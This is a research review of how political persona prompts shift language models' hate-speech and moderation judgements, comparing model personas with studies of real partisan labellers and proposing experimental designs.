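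Pihulski and Kocoń (2025), in *Language, Culture, and Ideology*, found evidence that model size is not the whole explanation. They asked eight models to judge about 300 tweets on the 2020 American election as four personas: a far-right conservative, a moderate conservative, a centrist and a progressive. Some were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They compared personas by correlation, which is 1 when two personas label every tweet alike, about 0 when their labels are unrelated, and negative when they tend to disagree.

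Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, separated the far right sharply from the progressive left, with correlations between the two sides' judgements ranging from −0.37 to 0.01. DeepSeek-V3, a very large model that does not reason before answering, hardly separated them. Its lowest correlation between any two personas was 0.41, and personas with opposing politics agreed almost as much as versions of the same persona in different languages. This suggests that size alone does not produce partisan judgements.

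The separation between political groups in the reasoning models is less impressive than it looks. The researchers wrote only one description for each group, and at least one nearly tells the model which labels to give: the moderate conservative "might label overtly vulgar or conspiratorial tweets as offensive, even from the right". A model that reasons before answering will probably follow such a description more closely than one that answers at once. The differences between the four groups were also uneven. Moderate conservatives and centrists gave similar labels, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.85, and most of the contrast came from the far-right persona.

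Given these results, model size is a plausible proxy for the ability to follow a description carefully. Larger models tend to be better at that, and reasoning also seems to help. The larger of the two Llama models was clearly more partisan, but the evidence does not show that size was the cause or that the trend continues beyond 70 billion parameters.

### Replications and newer models

A search found no study that repeats the Queensland moderation test on the leading models of 2026. The six models in the October study date from 2024 and early 2025, and companies have since released far more capable ones. Pihulski and Kocoń come closest to a replication, but they did not sort the tweets by target, so their results don't measure in-group defence. They also asked about offensiveness, which is a broader category than hate speech.

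Safety training may be as important as capability. Companies train their public models to refuse harmful requests and avoid offensive answers, while other developers release "uncensored" versions with little of that training. In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) gave political personas to both kinds of model and had them detect hate speech. The models with more safety training were more accurate (69.0% against 64.1%), and the personas influenced them less.

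Civelli and colleagues had called this an open question, and the answer is evidence against a simple forecast that newer models will be more partisan. Heavily trained commercial models may resist a political persona even if they understand it better. Selvaganapathy and Nasim are cautious about the cause, since the two kinds of model differ in more than their safety training. They also found large differences in how well the models handled attacks on different groups, and that the models handled irony poorly.

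### Other signs of partisan loyalty

Several studies outside moderation have found that personas judge political material by whose side it is on. The most carefully controlled, *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, used 1,075 posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties: Pedro Sánchez on the centre left, Alberto Núñez Feijóo on the centre right and Santiago Abascal on the radical right. The researchers removed the leaders' and parties' names from each post, then presented the same text four times, once with no author and once under each leader's name. Personas described by their values, with no political label, said whether they supported the post each time.

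Support ran from −1 to +1. The table shows how much each name changed it, compared with the same post without an author:

| Personas | Sánchez | Feijóo | Abascal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.047 | −0.116 | −0.288 |
| Right | −0.129 | −0.049 | −0.072 |

Every name reduced support for the posts it was added to, but left-wing personas were least harsh on Sánchez and right-wing ones on Feijóo. The personas showed loyalty mostly by marking down opponents, and seldom liked a post more because their own side had signed it. When a post was about corruption, however, left-wing personas penalised Sánchez's name as heavily as Feijóo's. In about two thirds of cases, adding a name did not change the answer.

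In the Queensland test, attacks on the left and attacks on the right were different posts. This design avoids that weakness, so only the name can explain the change. The prompt asked the model to play a role, but the partisan pattern appeared without any mention of left or right. Supporting a post is different from deciding whether to remove it, but the personas' ratings of how offensive each post was followed the same partisan pattern. A moderation model might therefore judge a post partly by its author if it knew who wrote it. The experiment used only gpt-oss-20b, so it is unclear how far the result applies to other models.

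*Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) compared partisan personas with a politically neutral one. With the neutral persona, models generally avoided strongly endorsing messages that used persuasion techniques. With partisan personas, their endorsements became much more polarised. The left-wing persona endorsed messages less when they used these techniques, while the right-wing persona endorsed messages about equally whether or not they used them.

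Motivated reasoning means weighing information so as to reach the conclusion one prefers. The Spanish study cites work by Dash and colleagues in which models given political personas judged evidence by how well it fitted their assigned identity. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) instead tested models without personas, using four political experiments first run on people. In one of the original experiments, researchers encouraged some participants to side with their party and others to be accurate, then had them read about an American energy law and rate their support for it. The models did not reproduce the human results.

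That contrast suggests that much of the partisan behaviour comes from the instruction to adopt a persona. Models without a persona are not necessarily neutral, because a model that does not reason like human partisans can still treat attacks on one party more leniently than attacks on the other.

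## Separating the effect of politics from the effect of wording

A political persona changes the wording of a prompt as well as its politics, and a language model may react to the wording. Debevc and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this for hate speech and found that changing a persona's politics moved the models' judgements about as much as rewording the persona or the instructions did. Their design is good at measuring how strict a persona makes a model overall, but it could not have detected in-group defence.

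### What else a persona changes

Civelli and colleagues describe their no-persona prompt as free of confounds such as added length. The persona prompts are longer, so a difference in results between the two could come from the length, the persona, or the instruction to share the persona's biases.

Attributing the whole effect of a persona prompt to the persona can be misleading. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) asked models to predict how individual people had rated the toxicity of tweets, with and without details about each person. Adding the details raised the share of the variation in ratings that Llama-2-70b's predictions accounted for from 17% to 40%, but the details themselves accounted for only about 3% of the variation. Most of the gain almost certainly came from something else about the longer prompt, which may have made the task clearer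 to a model with no training in following instructions.

A change in wording can also look like a change in politics. In one version of their questionnaire, Debevc and colleagues told the models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". This instruction moved the models' social scores 0.59 to 3.12 points in the authoritarian direction when they wrote out an answer before choosing an option. Their agreement rose nearly as much for a statement about astrology as for one about racial superiority. The instruction probably made them more willing to agree with any statement.

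### Controls for wording

A no-persona prompt is more useful for comparison when the rest of the prompt stays the same. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues, 2026) removed only the persona and kept the answer format and the instruction to reason step by step. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) also tested an empty description in place of the persona, "a person of any gender, any race, any age". GPT-4o and Claude gave similar ratings with the empty description and with none, so the extra length seems to have mattered little for those models.

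A centrist persona is a closer match for a partisan one than a prompt with no persona is, because it also asks the model to play a role but doesn't push it to a political extreme. A model told to be a centrist may keep its default leaning, so the centrist persona isn't a neutral standard. But if centrist, left-wing and right-wing personas all make a model flag fewer posts than it does with no persona, the role-play is a more likely cause than the politics.

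Researchers can also use a persona with no political content. Schäfer and colleagues gave models personas with a height, a star sign, a house number and a favourite colour, then asked them to rate how offensive or polite a text was. These placebo details sometimes changed the ratings more than real demographic details did, but in no consistent direction. The demographic details moved offensiveness ratings by an average of 0.19 points for GPT-4o and 0.16 for Claude on a five-point scale. A shift of that size means little unless it is consistently in the same direction.

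Personality descriptions can have much larger effects. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, assigned the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types to four small models and asked them to label hate speech. Qwen2.5-7B labelled 63% of about 20,600 tweets differently as an ENFP than as an ESFP, though these types differ in only one letter. As an ESFP it favoured "yes" for every tweet, so this was an extreme threshold shift. If one description had been left-wing and the other right-wing, the result would have looked like strong political bias.

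The comparison by Yang and colleagues is more encouraging for political tests. They had three models label 500 posts as 21 different personas, each defined by one attribute, such as age, religion or political view. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for more than two raters. Political content clearly increased disagreement in Mistral-Medium, where agreement was 0.57 among the political personas and at least 0.83 among the personas in every other category. It may have increased it slightly in GPT-OSS-120B, where agreement was 0.81 among the political personas and 0.84 to 0.86 in the other categories. In Qwen3-32B, personas with different levels of education disagreed as much as those with different politics.

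*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) warns that changing one attribute of a persona can also change behaviour related to attributes the prompt leaves unspecified. For example, a model told only that a persona is right-wing may also respond as if the persona were older or more religious. Giving both personas the same age and religion, as with occupation, would reduce this problem.

Rewording the persona is another essential check. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) identifies nine common formats, which combine three ways of assigning the role ("You are…", "Think of…" or an interview) with three ways of describing the person. Researchers disagree about how much such choices matter. *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2023) found that the formulation of the prompt had a strong influence across seven datasets, whereas Hu and Collier found little change when they reordered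 or paraphrased the personal details. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) tested two newer models on interpersonal advice and found that the main effects kept their direction under three wordings but changed in size. One wording may therefore be enough to find the direction of an effect, but it is a poor basis for estimating its size.

Suppose a model's average hate score varies across wordings of the same persona with a standard deviation of 0.10. If researchers use one wording for the left and one for the right, the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 0.14 from wording alone. Averaging over ten independent wordings on each side reduces this to about 0.045. The instructions and the answer format need similar variation, because every persona in an experiment may share the same badly worded instruction.

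### How Debevc and colleagues tested hate speech

Debevc and colleagues used the eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models from their questionnaire study. Each prompt contained a post and named an identity group, and the model had to decide whether the post was hate speech against that group. The researchers measured the probability the model gave to the "hateful" option instead of having it write an answer. This can reveal a small shift even when the final label stays the same.

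The posts came from Hate-Identity, the collection the Queensland team used for general hate speech. Debevc and colleagues took 666 hateful and 666 harmless posts for each of ten identity groups, 13,320 in total. Their sample therefore contained far more hateful posts about Christians, men and white people than a random sample of the same size would.

There were six political conditions: no persona, a centrist, and one persona for each quadrant of the political compass. For each model and condition, the researchers drew 300 prompt configurations. A configuration combined:

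- one of six options for introductory context, including none
- one of ten instructions
- a short or long persona description, each in one of five wordings
- one of ten target groups

That makes 6,000 possible combinations for each persona. The researchers chose among them by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the draws evenly across the options, so each instruction appears about 30 times. This method gives good estimates of the average effect of each option while testing only a fraction of the combinations. It is less suited to finding effects that depend on a particular combination, such as a persona that changes the judgements only under one instruction. To save computing time, the researchers did not vary the order or format of the answers in this test.

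### How they divided the variance

The analysis asks how much the average probability of "hateful" changes when one part of the prompt changes. In this invented example, there are two personas and two instructions:

| | Instruction A | Instruction B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing persona | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Right-wing persona | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

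The persona averages are each 0.03 from the overall average, so the standard deviation due to persona is 0.03. The standard deviation due to the instructions is 0.05. Variances (squared standard deviations) add, so the total variance is 0.03² + 0.05² = 0.0034, and the total standard deviation is about 0.058. Real data also contains residual variance, which is left over partly because certain combinations of persona and instruction have effects of their own.

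Debevc and colleagues separated the political condition from the wording of the persona within each condition. They also measured how unsure the models were about individual posts:

| Source of variation | Standard deviation in the probability of "hateful" |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about individual posts | 0.20 to 0.37 |
| Instruction wording | 0.06 to 0.10, but 0.22 in Gemma 3 1B |
| Political condition, persona wording and context | 0.02 to 0.14 each |

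Uncertainty about individual posts is the largest component, but it isn't an alternative explanation to the persona. If a model gives a post a probability p of being hateful, the variance is p(1 − p). The standard deviation is 0.50 when p is 0.5 and still 0.20 when p is 0.96, so even a confident model will have a large value in the first row.

Changing the persona's politics did not affect the models' hate-speech judgements noticeably more than changing the wording of the persona, the context or the instructions. The same models had moved by several points on the questionnaire's 20-point scale when given political personas. Debevc and colleagues reasonably conclude that a large shift on the questionnaire does not lead to an equally large shift in hate-speech judgements.

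### Are the effects modest?

A standard deviation can make the gap between personas look smaller than it is. Debevc and colleagues report the effects of politics and persona wording as standard deviations between 0.02 and 0.13. If the six political conditions have a standard deviation of 0.13, the strictest and most lenient of them must differ by at least 0.24 in the average probability of "hateful", which a platform would notice. If the standard deviation is 0.02, the difference could be as small as 0.04, which is modest.

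The comparison with target groups does not help separate the effect of politics from the effect of wording. Debevc and colleagues compare the 0.13 with differences in AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen hateful post a higher hate probability than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. With no persona, average AUC across the eight models ranged from 0.57 for posts about women to 0.69 for posts about LGBTQ+ people.

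These numbers measure different things. AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks posts. If a persona raised every post's hate probability without changing that order, the model might flag twice as many posts while its AUC stayed the same. A fair comparison would show how much the average probability varies between target groups, or how much AUC varies between personas.

The AUC figures show that detection was weak. At 0.57, when given one hateful and one harmless post, the model assigns the harmless post the higher hate probability about 43% of the time. Gemma 3 27B without a persona caught about 74% of the hateful posts but also flagged nearly half of the harmless ones, based on the published precision and recall. In the Queensland study, Llama 3.1 70B with personas wrongly flagged only 20% to 24% of harmless posts from the same collection. The models, prompts and mix of target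 groups all differed, so the cause of this gap is unclear. But a model that struggles to recognise hate speech is poorly suited to detecting subtle political differences in what counts as hateful.

A more serious limitation is that the analysis combines all ten target groups. When Debevc and colleagues studied wording, they analysed each political condition separately because opposite shifts could otherwise cancel out. Shifts can also cancel out across target groups. If a right-wing persona flags more attacks on Christians and fewer on Muslims, its overall average may not change.

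Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) found this kind of cancellation in a related setting. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, they gave demographic profiles to 23 models and compared the models' ratings with those of real people from each group. On average, the profiles seemed to make little difference to models trained to follow instructions, but the results for each group showed that the profiles had moved the models' ratings closer to those of some groups and further from those of others.

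Debevc and colleagues could check whether effects cancel out across target groups without running another experiment. Each persona probably has about 30 configurations per target group, enough for a separate comparison within each group. They published results by target group only for the condition with no persona.

### The sentiment test

Political personas had a clearer effect in Debevc and colleagues' second task, in which the models classified the sentiment towards the subject of a debate topic as positive or negative. The task covered 30 topics. The researchers again used 300 prompt configurations per model and condition, but this time they also varied the order and format of the answers.

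Every type of political persona reduced agreement with the reference labels. The table shows the average change in accuracy from the no-persona condition. The categories overlap because a libertarian-left persona counts as both libertarian and left-wing.

| Personas | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Libertarian | −11.7 |
| Right-wing | −11.1 |
| Left-wing | −9.9 |
| Authoritarian | −9.3 |
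| Centrist | −2.6 |

The centrist persona is a useful control because it also added a role to the prompt. It caused a much smaller drop, so role-play alone probably doesn't explain the drop seen with the other personas. Results also varied more between political conditions in the bigger models, while the wording of each persona mattered much less.

These results don't show that one political side is better at judging sentiment. With only 30 topics, a fall of 10 percentage points is three topics, and the gaps between the four political categories are small. The models may also have given the persona's opinion of a topic instead of identifying the sentiment in its wording. That would still be a problem for a platform that wanted a description of the text.

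### What a small share of variance can hide

Hu and Collier's study gave an early reason to expect personas to have small effects. Across ten sets of human judgements on matters such as toxicity, irony and politeness, the available information about the raters explained at most 10.6% of the variation. The text itself usually mattered far more. By contrast, similar information explained 72% of the variation in how Americans said they had voted in the 2012 presidential election.

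On survey questions where personal details strongly predicted people's answers, a 70-billion-parameter model captured up to 81% of the variation that a simple statistical model could explain. Where the details explained less than 10% of the variation in answers, the model often captured almost none of it. This fits the contrast in the results of Debevc and colleagues, since a political description predicts someone's answers to a political questionnaire much better than their reaction to a particular post.

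A political difference can matter even when it explains only a small share of the variance. If left-wing personas flag 60% of a set of posts and right-wing personas flag 40%, the left-wing personas flag 2,000 more posts in every 10,000. Yet politics explains only 4% of the variance in the individual decisions, because most of the variance comes from differences between posts and between personas on the same side.

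### How both sets of results can hold

The two teams largely agree on general hate speech. In the Queensland study, the detection rates of Llama 3.1 70B's four persona groups have a standard deviation of about 0.02, at the bottom of the range that Debevc and colleagues report. A detection rate is not quite the same as an average probability, but both measure overall strictness.

The Queensland evidence for in-group defence comes from attacks on political groups. Debevc and colleagues did not include such attacks, and their averaging would also have hidden most of the effect. With equal numbers of attacks on Democrats and Republicans, Llama 3.1 70B's left-wing personas would flag 60.2% of the posts and its right-wing personas 58.5%. The difference is less than 2 percentage points because the gaps between the personas on attacks against each party are much larger but run in opposite directions.

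The reversal is also hard to explain as a simple effect of prompt wording. Both sides used the same template, and with 200 descriptions on each side, one oddly worded description would have little effect on the average. If right-wing descriptions were longer, and longer prompts made the model stricter, the right-wing personas should have flagged more attacks on both parties, not just on Republicans.

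The size of the reversal is much less certain, because the Queensland team used only one moderation template. That template told the model to reflect the persona's biases, which may have enlarged the reversal. Repeating the test on political posts with the range of instructions that Debevc and colleagues used, plus centrist and non-political personas, would show how much of the reversal remains.

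### Reasoning and long conversations

Debevc and colleagues measured hate-speech judgements without letting the models reason beforehand, so their results may not apply to systems that reason first. On the questionnaire, turning on Qwen 3's thinking mode moved economic scores 0.33 points to the left on average and roughly halved the area over which the scores spread on the political compass. The two modes also used different sampling settings, so reasoning may not be the only cause. The narrower spread does not guarantee neutrality, since the scores also moved.

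Personas can also fade as a conversation goes on. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play fictional characters in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The models gradually went back to behaving as they did without a persona, especially when users asked for help with ordinary tasks instead of talking to the character about itself. This happened well within the amount of text the models could process, so they still had the opening instruction.

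The moderation experiments avoid this problem because the model judges each post in a fresh prompt. A system that judged hundreds of posts in one conversation might apply a political persona strongly at first and weakly later. This is a prediction, because the study used non-political characters and tasks other than moderation. Researchers could test it by placing the same posts at the beginning and end of a long session.

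## Whether political personas judge posts as real people do

Left-wing and right-wing people judge hateful posts differently, but there is little evidence that personas reproduce those differences accurately. In the largest direct comparison, personas differed from one another far less than the people they imitated did. In simulations of social media, political personas have tended to be more partisan than real people. A search found no study in which personas and real partisans judged the same attacks on political groups.

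Unless personas are compared with real people, a persona test may be measuring a stereotype. Suppose real left-wing people label 60 of 100 attacks on the left hateful, and real right-wing people label 50 of them. Personas that label 60 and 50 match real people. Personas that label 56 and 54 understate the difference, and personas that label 80 and 30 exaggerate it. A researcher who saw only the 80 and 30 would conclude that the two sides are 50 points apart, when the real gap is 10.

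### How real partisans differ

The best-known evidence about labellers' politics comes from Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*. They asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five were vulgar. More conservative people rated the anti-Black posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.37) and less racist (−0.44). Political leaning thus accounted for about 14% of the variation in how offensive people found these posts. Scores on a scale of racist beliefs predicted both ratings better, with correlations of −0.51 and −0.57.

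Conservatives rated the posts in African American English as more toxic than liberals did, so they were not more lenient in general. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and racist beliefs again predicted lower toxicity ratings for anti-Black posts. Political leaning was not a significant predictor this time. A persona that specifies only that someone is conservative therefore omits the information that best predicts that person's ratings.

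In *Illusory interparty disagreement* (2024), Solomon, Hall and colleagues described hateful posts to 3,357 Americans and asked what they would do if they ran the platform. The researchers randomly varied the group under attack, the party and job of the post's author, and the severity of the language. In most cases, Democrats were 10 to 20 percentage points more likely than Republicans to choose removal. But both parties prioritized removing attacks on Black people and Jews over attacks on white people, and neither was harsher on authors from the other party. Only Democrats prioritized removing attacks on Palestinians, which was the one clear disagreement over targets.

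This is mostly a threshold shift, and the Queensland personas shifted in the same direction. On general hate speech, Llama 3.1 70B's libertarian-left personas caught about 10 percentage points more of the hateful posts than its authoritarian-right ones. That gap is at the low end of the range among people, even though the personas were political extremes and the survey included ordinary party supporters. However, the survey asked about removing posts, whereas the personas labelled them as hateful or not. A person can find a post hateful and still want it to stay up, so the gap over removal may be wider than the gap over labels.

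Studies of misinformation also find that the parties differ mainly in how much they want removed. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, showed 1,120 partisans headlines and told them that fact-checkers had found the headlines false. Democrats wanted to remove 69% of the headlines and Republicans 34%. Democrats were 11 points less willing to remove headlines that helped their own side, while Republicans were equally willing to remove headlines that helped either party. In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, a survey of 2,564 people, support for removal again differed by party, but the party of the account's owner had little or no effect.

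Posts about elections may produce the opposite pattern. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, had 34 people label posts about the 2024 American election, and those further to the right labelled more of them as hate speech. With so few people, one or two strict conservatives could account for the result. The definition of hate speech was also unusually broad, because it included false statements that damage someone's reputation. Still, a right-wing persona that is always more lenient may misrepresent how right-wing people judge election posts, which matter most in a test of political bias.

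### People who moderate their opponents

None of these studies measured how people judge attacks on their own political side. The closest evidence about people is on how they moderate political arguments. In *Censoring Political Opposition Online*, Ashokkumar, Talaifar and colleagues recorded Americans' views on abortion and, two weeks later, asked them to help moderate a blog. The 223 people who completed the first experiment read 40 comments: 15 pro-choice, 15 pro-life and 10 about other subjects.

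On average, participants deleted 25.6% of the comments that opposed their position and 20.4% of those that agreed with it. Nearly all of this bias came from people who saw the cause as part of who they were. People with a weak attachment to the cause deleted both kinds at about the same rate. Those with a strong attachment also favoured their own side when the comments were inoffensive.

Averaging the two sides puts the Queensland results in the same form. In the table, "against own side" means attacks on the Democrats for left-wing personas and attacks on the Republicans for right-wing ones.

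| Who judged | Flagged or deleted, against own side | Flagged or deleted, against other side | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, all | 25.6% | 20.4% | 5.2 |
| People strongly attached to the cause | 29.6% | 15.8% | 13.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B personas | 47.7% | 46.4% | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B personas | 50.6% | 44.8% | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B personas | 66.5% | 52.3% | 14.2 |

The most partisan model shows about the same gap as strongly committed people. As an odds ratio, the people's gap is larger (about 2.2 against 1.8), because they deleted far fewer comments overall. The comparison is rough, since the people were deleting comments about abortion, many of them polite, while the models were labelling abuse aimed at parties. It does suggest that the in-group defence in Llama 3.1 70B is not too large to be a realistic imitation of committed partisans, but it can't show that the model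 flags the same posts as they would.

Volunteer moderators behave similarly outside the laboratory. Godfrey (2024), in *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*, interviewed Justin Huang of the University of Michigan, whose team studied more than a hundred local communities on Reddit. Moderators were more likely to remove comments that opposed their politics, and Huang said that the bias was "not limited to any one side". *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) drew on 2.8 million removed comments from 100 communities. Moderators removed comments supporting or opposing Donald Trump, depending on the community.

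Records of removals can't fully separate bias from behaviour, since people may be ruder in communities where they are outnumbered. The abortion experiment separates the two better because the researchers chose the comments. But the pro-life comments in the first experiment may have been milder than the pro-choice ones, which could explain why pro-life participants appeared more biased. The researchers matched the comments for offensiveness in the second experiment, and selective deletion appeared in all three experiments.

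### Personas compared with human labellers

Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, made the largest direct comparison, using political ideology among other traits. They started with about 136,000 labels that 8,472 people had given to posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. For each label, they gave a model the labeller's traits and had it judge the same post. Then, for each combination of a trait and a target group, they tested whether people with that trait labelled posts about that group differently from everyone else.

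People differed significantly in 900 of 1,950 combinations (46%), while personas differed in only 65 (3.3%). In the 36 combinations where both differed, the direction and strength of the human differences did not predict those of the personas (correlation −0.105). The main model was Solar, with 10.7 billion parameters, and three other small models gave similar results.

Part of the contrast may come from the statistical test, which treats every label as separate evidence even though each person labelled about 17 posts. One unusually strict person can make a small group look different, whereas a model's labels don't have this individual variation when it plays several people with similar traits. The 46% therefore probably overstates how much social groups differ.

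The study also provides little evidence about political personas in particular. Its main results combine all the traits, each prompt could include up to eight of them, and none of the targets was a political group. The word "conservative" might have little effect on a model's judgments when it is listed with age, income and religion, but a strong effect when politics is the whole description.

The personas differed rarely, but some of their differences were extreme. When Christian personas disagreed with other personas about hate against bisexual people, the Christian personas were more lenient in about 92% of cases. A model can therefore understate most differences between groups and still exaggerate a few.

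Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, tested whether personas are better at recognising hate aimed at their own group. They used 1,200 statements about six groups, including Muslims, women and Black people, and did not include politics as a trait. With short personas, Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved much as theories of group loyalty predict. It missed 60% of the hateful statements about women when given a woman's persona and 69% when given a man's. But it missed only 46% without a persona, and for all six groups it missed fewer hateful statements without a persona than with one from inside or outside the group.

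The study does not show whether real men and women differ by those 9 points, because it scored the personas against existing labels rather than labels from matching people. Its longer personas also show how a stereotype can bring politics into a persona. To judge a statement about immigrants, the system looked up nativism and xenophobia on Wikipedia, then wrote a Catholic persona who favours stricter border controls. Catholics hold many views on immigration, but the system assigned the model this one.

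Two other studies used human ratings from known groups, but neither grouped people by politics. Occhipinti and colleagues used gender, age, race and education, and *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) used gender, race and education. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, the Spanish study of party leaders, did include politics. It compared its personas with 48 national surveys, in which about 176,000 people rated the same leaders. Left-wing, centrist and right-wing personas each ranked the leaders in the same order as the matching group of Spaniards.

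That match covers only the order. The study could not test whether the personas exaggerated, because their reactions to a name and the public's ratings of a leader are on different scales. The match held in every survey up to June 2024, when the model's knowledge ends, but weakened among right-wing respondents from 2025. A persona may therefore represent the partisans of a few years ago, which is a particular problem for moderation because new insults and controversies keep appearing.

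### When personas become caricatures

Models often exaggerate when both the persona and the task are openly political. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) found that partisan personas used hashtags such as #MAGA up to 10 to 15 times as often in their posts as real users did. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) found that personas' answers differed from human averages before anyone had read the study's briefing material. This may be because a party label and a question are enough to produce a partisan stereotype.

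Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, traced the exaggeration to particular sentences in the persona descriptions. They built personas from the answers of real people in a large American election survey and placed 500 of them on a simulated version of Twitter. With full descriptions, the personas split almost completely into two partisan networks. When the researchers removed each persona's party, its 2020 vote and the lists of things it loved or hated, ties between the parties rose towards the levels in real Twitter networks, although the descriptions still included each persona's ideology and the issues it cared about.

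They suggest that the cause is salience, meaning how much a fact about someone matters at a given moment. A survey asks everyone about politics, including people who seldom think about it. A persona turns each answer into an instruction that applies to every decision, so someone who rated a politician 10 out of 100 becomes a character who always "hates" that politician. Making the personas longer by adding non-political interests did not reduce the polarisation.

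The same problem may affect the Queensland political personas more strongly. A description such as "a socialist advocate" mentions almost nothing but politics, and the prompt told the model to reflect the persona's biases. A real socialist who moderates posts also has a sense of fairness and perhaps friends who vote the other way. This is a reason to expect the personas to exaggerate, although the rough comparison with committed human moderators shows no clear sign of it.

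Models may also learn stereotypes from what partisans write about each other. Solomon and colleagues asked participants to predict the other side's decisions. Democrats overestimated how often Republicans would remove attacks on white people and underestimated how often they would remove attacks on Black people. Republicans underestimated how often Democrats would remove attacks on white people or Jews. If a model's training data contains many such mistakes, its Republican persona could resemble a Democrat's idea of a Republican. No one appears to have tested this for moderation.

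### What poor resemblance undermines

These doubts matter most for claims about people. A persona experiment can't establish that left-wing people are stricter about hate speech, or that partisans excuse attacks on their opponents. Researchers need studies of people to show that. Even when a persona result agrees with those studies, as the threshold shift on general hate speech does, the human studies are still the reason to believe the claim.

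Using personas in place of human labellers is also risky. The labels will contain less disagreement than the public would show if the personas understate real political differences, and disagreements that hardly exist among real people if they exaggerate them. Averaging the labels of a left-wing persona and a right-wing one corrects for this only if their errors happen to cancel out.

A more cautious approach is to ask the model for a prediction that can be checked against human ratings. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) prompts the model to estimate how a broad group of people would split over a post, then predict whether a particular labeller's group would find it more offensive, less offensive or about the same. This separates the model's assessment of the post from its assessment of the group.

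The claim that an instruction can change a moderator's decisions holds even if personas misrepresent real partisans, because a label affects users whether or not a real partisan would have agreed with it. A caricature could even do more harm than a real partisan, since opposing partisans agree about much of what should be removed.

### The missing experiment

To settle the question, researchers would need real partisans and personas built to match them to judge the same political posts. Existing labels often can't be used for this comparison because many projects don't record their labellers' politics. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of anti-immigrant comments on TikTok, lists this as a limitation of its data.

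The posts should be written for a paired-post test and balanced between abuse and fair criticism. Each participant would see one post from each pair and say whether it is hate speech. They would answer separately whether a platform should remove it, since views on free speech affect that answer more directly. The posts should be recent, and people and models should judge them under the same written definition of hate speech.

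About 500 supporters of each party would be enough to estimate the average gap between the two deletion rates precisely. In the first abortion experiment, that gap had a standard deviation of about 20 points across participants, judging from the published figures. With the same spread, 1,000 people would give a margin of error of about 1.2 points, not counting uncertainty from the choice of posts. The sample should include weak as well as strong partisans, because only strongly attached participants showed the bias in that experiment.

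Researchers would then build several personas for each participant. One might contain only the person's party, another their full survey answers, and a third a short description in the Queensland style. Running each persona with and without the instruction to reflect its biases would show how much that instruction widens the gap between partisan personas. If real partisans differed by 5 points and their personas by 15, the personas would overstate the real difference, and comparing the versions would help identify which wording was responsible.

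Two further comparisons would show whether the model is simulating a person or only a party. The first tests whether a persona built from one Republican predicts that person's labels better than a persona built from another Republican does. If it doesn't, the individual details add nothing. The second requires participants to guess how a typical supporter of the other party would label each post. If the Republican personas' labels are closer to the Democrats' guesses than to the Republicans' real answers, the model has learned Democrats' stereotype of Republicans.

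## Whether a persona test reveals the model's own leaning

A gap between left-wing and right-wing personas shows that a model can be steered, but not that it leans either way without a persona. To find a default leaning, researchers also need the model's decisions with no persona and an independent standard of fairness. The Queensland team published neither for the political posts, so their persona results can't support Demartini's statement in the University of Queensland announcement that moderation outputs "reflect embedded ideological biases". Tests without personas come closer to showing a default leaning, but the most direct result on the American parties dates from January 2023.

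### From a gap to a leaning

The inference has three steps:

1. Compare the left-wing personas with the right-wing ones. If their decisions differ, the model is steerable.
2. Run the same posts with no persona and see which side's decisions the baseline resembles.
3. Check that the halfway point between the personas is fair. Without this, a baseline close to one side doesn't show a leaning.

The three models below are invented. Each judges 100 attacks on the left and the same 100 attacks rewritten to name the right. Each pair of numbers gives how many attacks on the left the model flags, then how many on the right.

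| Model | Left-wing persona | Right-wing persona | No persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70, 50 | 50, 70 | 60, 60 |
| Q | 70, 50 | 50, 70 | 68, 52 |
| R | 62, 58 | 30, 90 | 60, 60 |

Models P and Q have identical gaps between their personas. Without a persona, P treats the two sides equally and Q protects the left more. A simple formula locates the baseline between the personas:

position = (baseline − right-wing persona) ÷ (left-wing persona − right-wing persona)

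A position of 0 matches the right-wing persona, and 1 matches the left-wing persona. For attacks on the left, P's position is (60 − 50)/(70 − 50) = 0.5 and Q's is (68 − 50)/(70 − 50) = 0.9.

Model R is an example of why the third step matters. Its position is (60 − 30)/(62 − 30) = 0.94, even closer to the left-wing persona than Q's, but it flags the same number of attacks on each side. Its left-wing persona is mild and its right-wing persona is extreme, so a fair baseline falls close to the left-wing persona.

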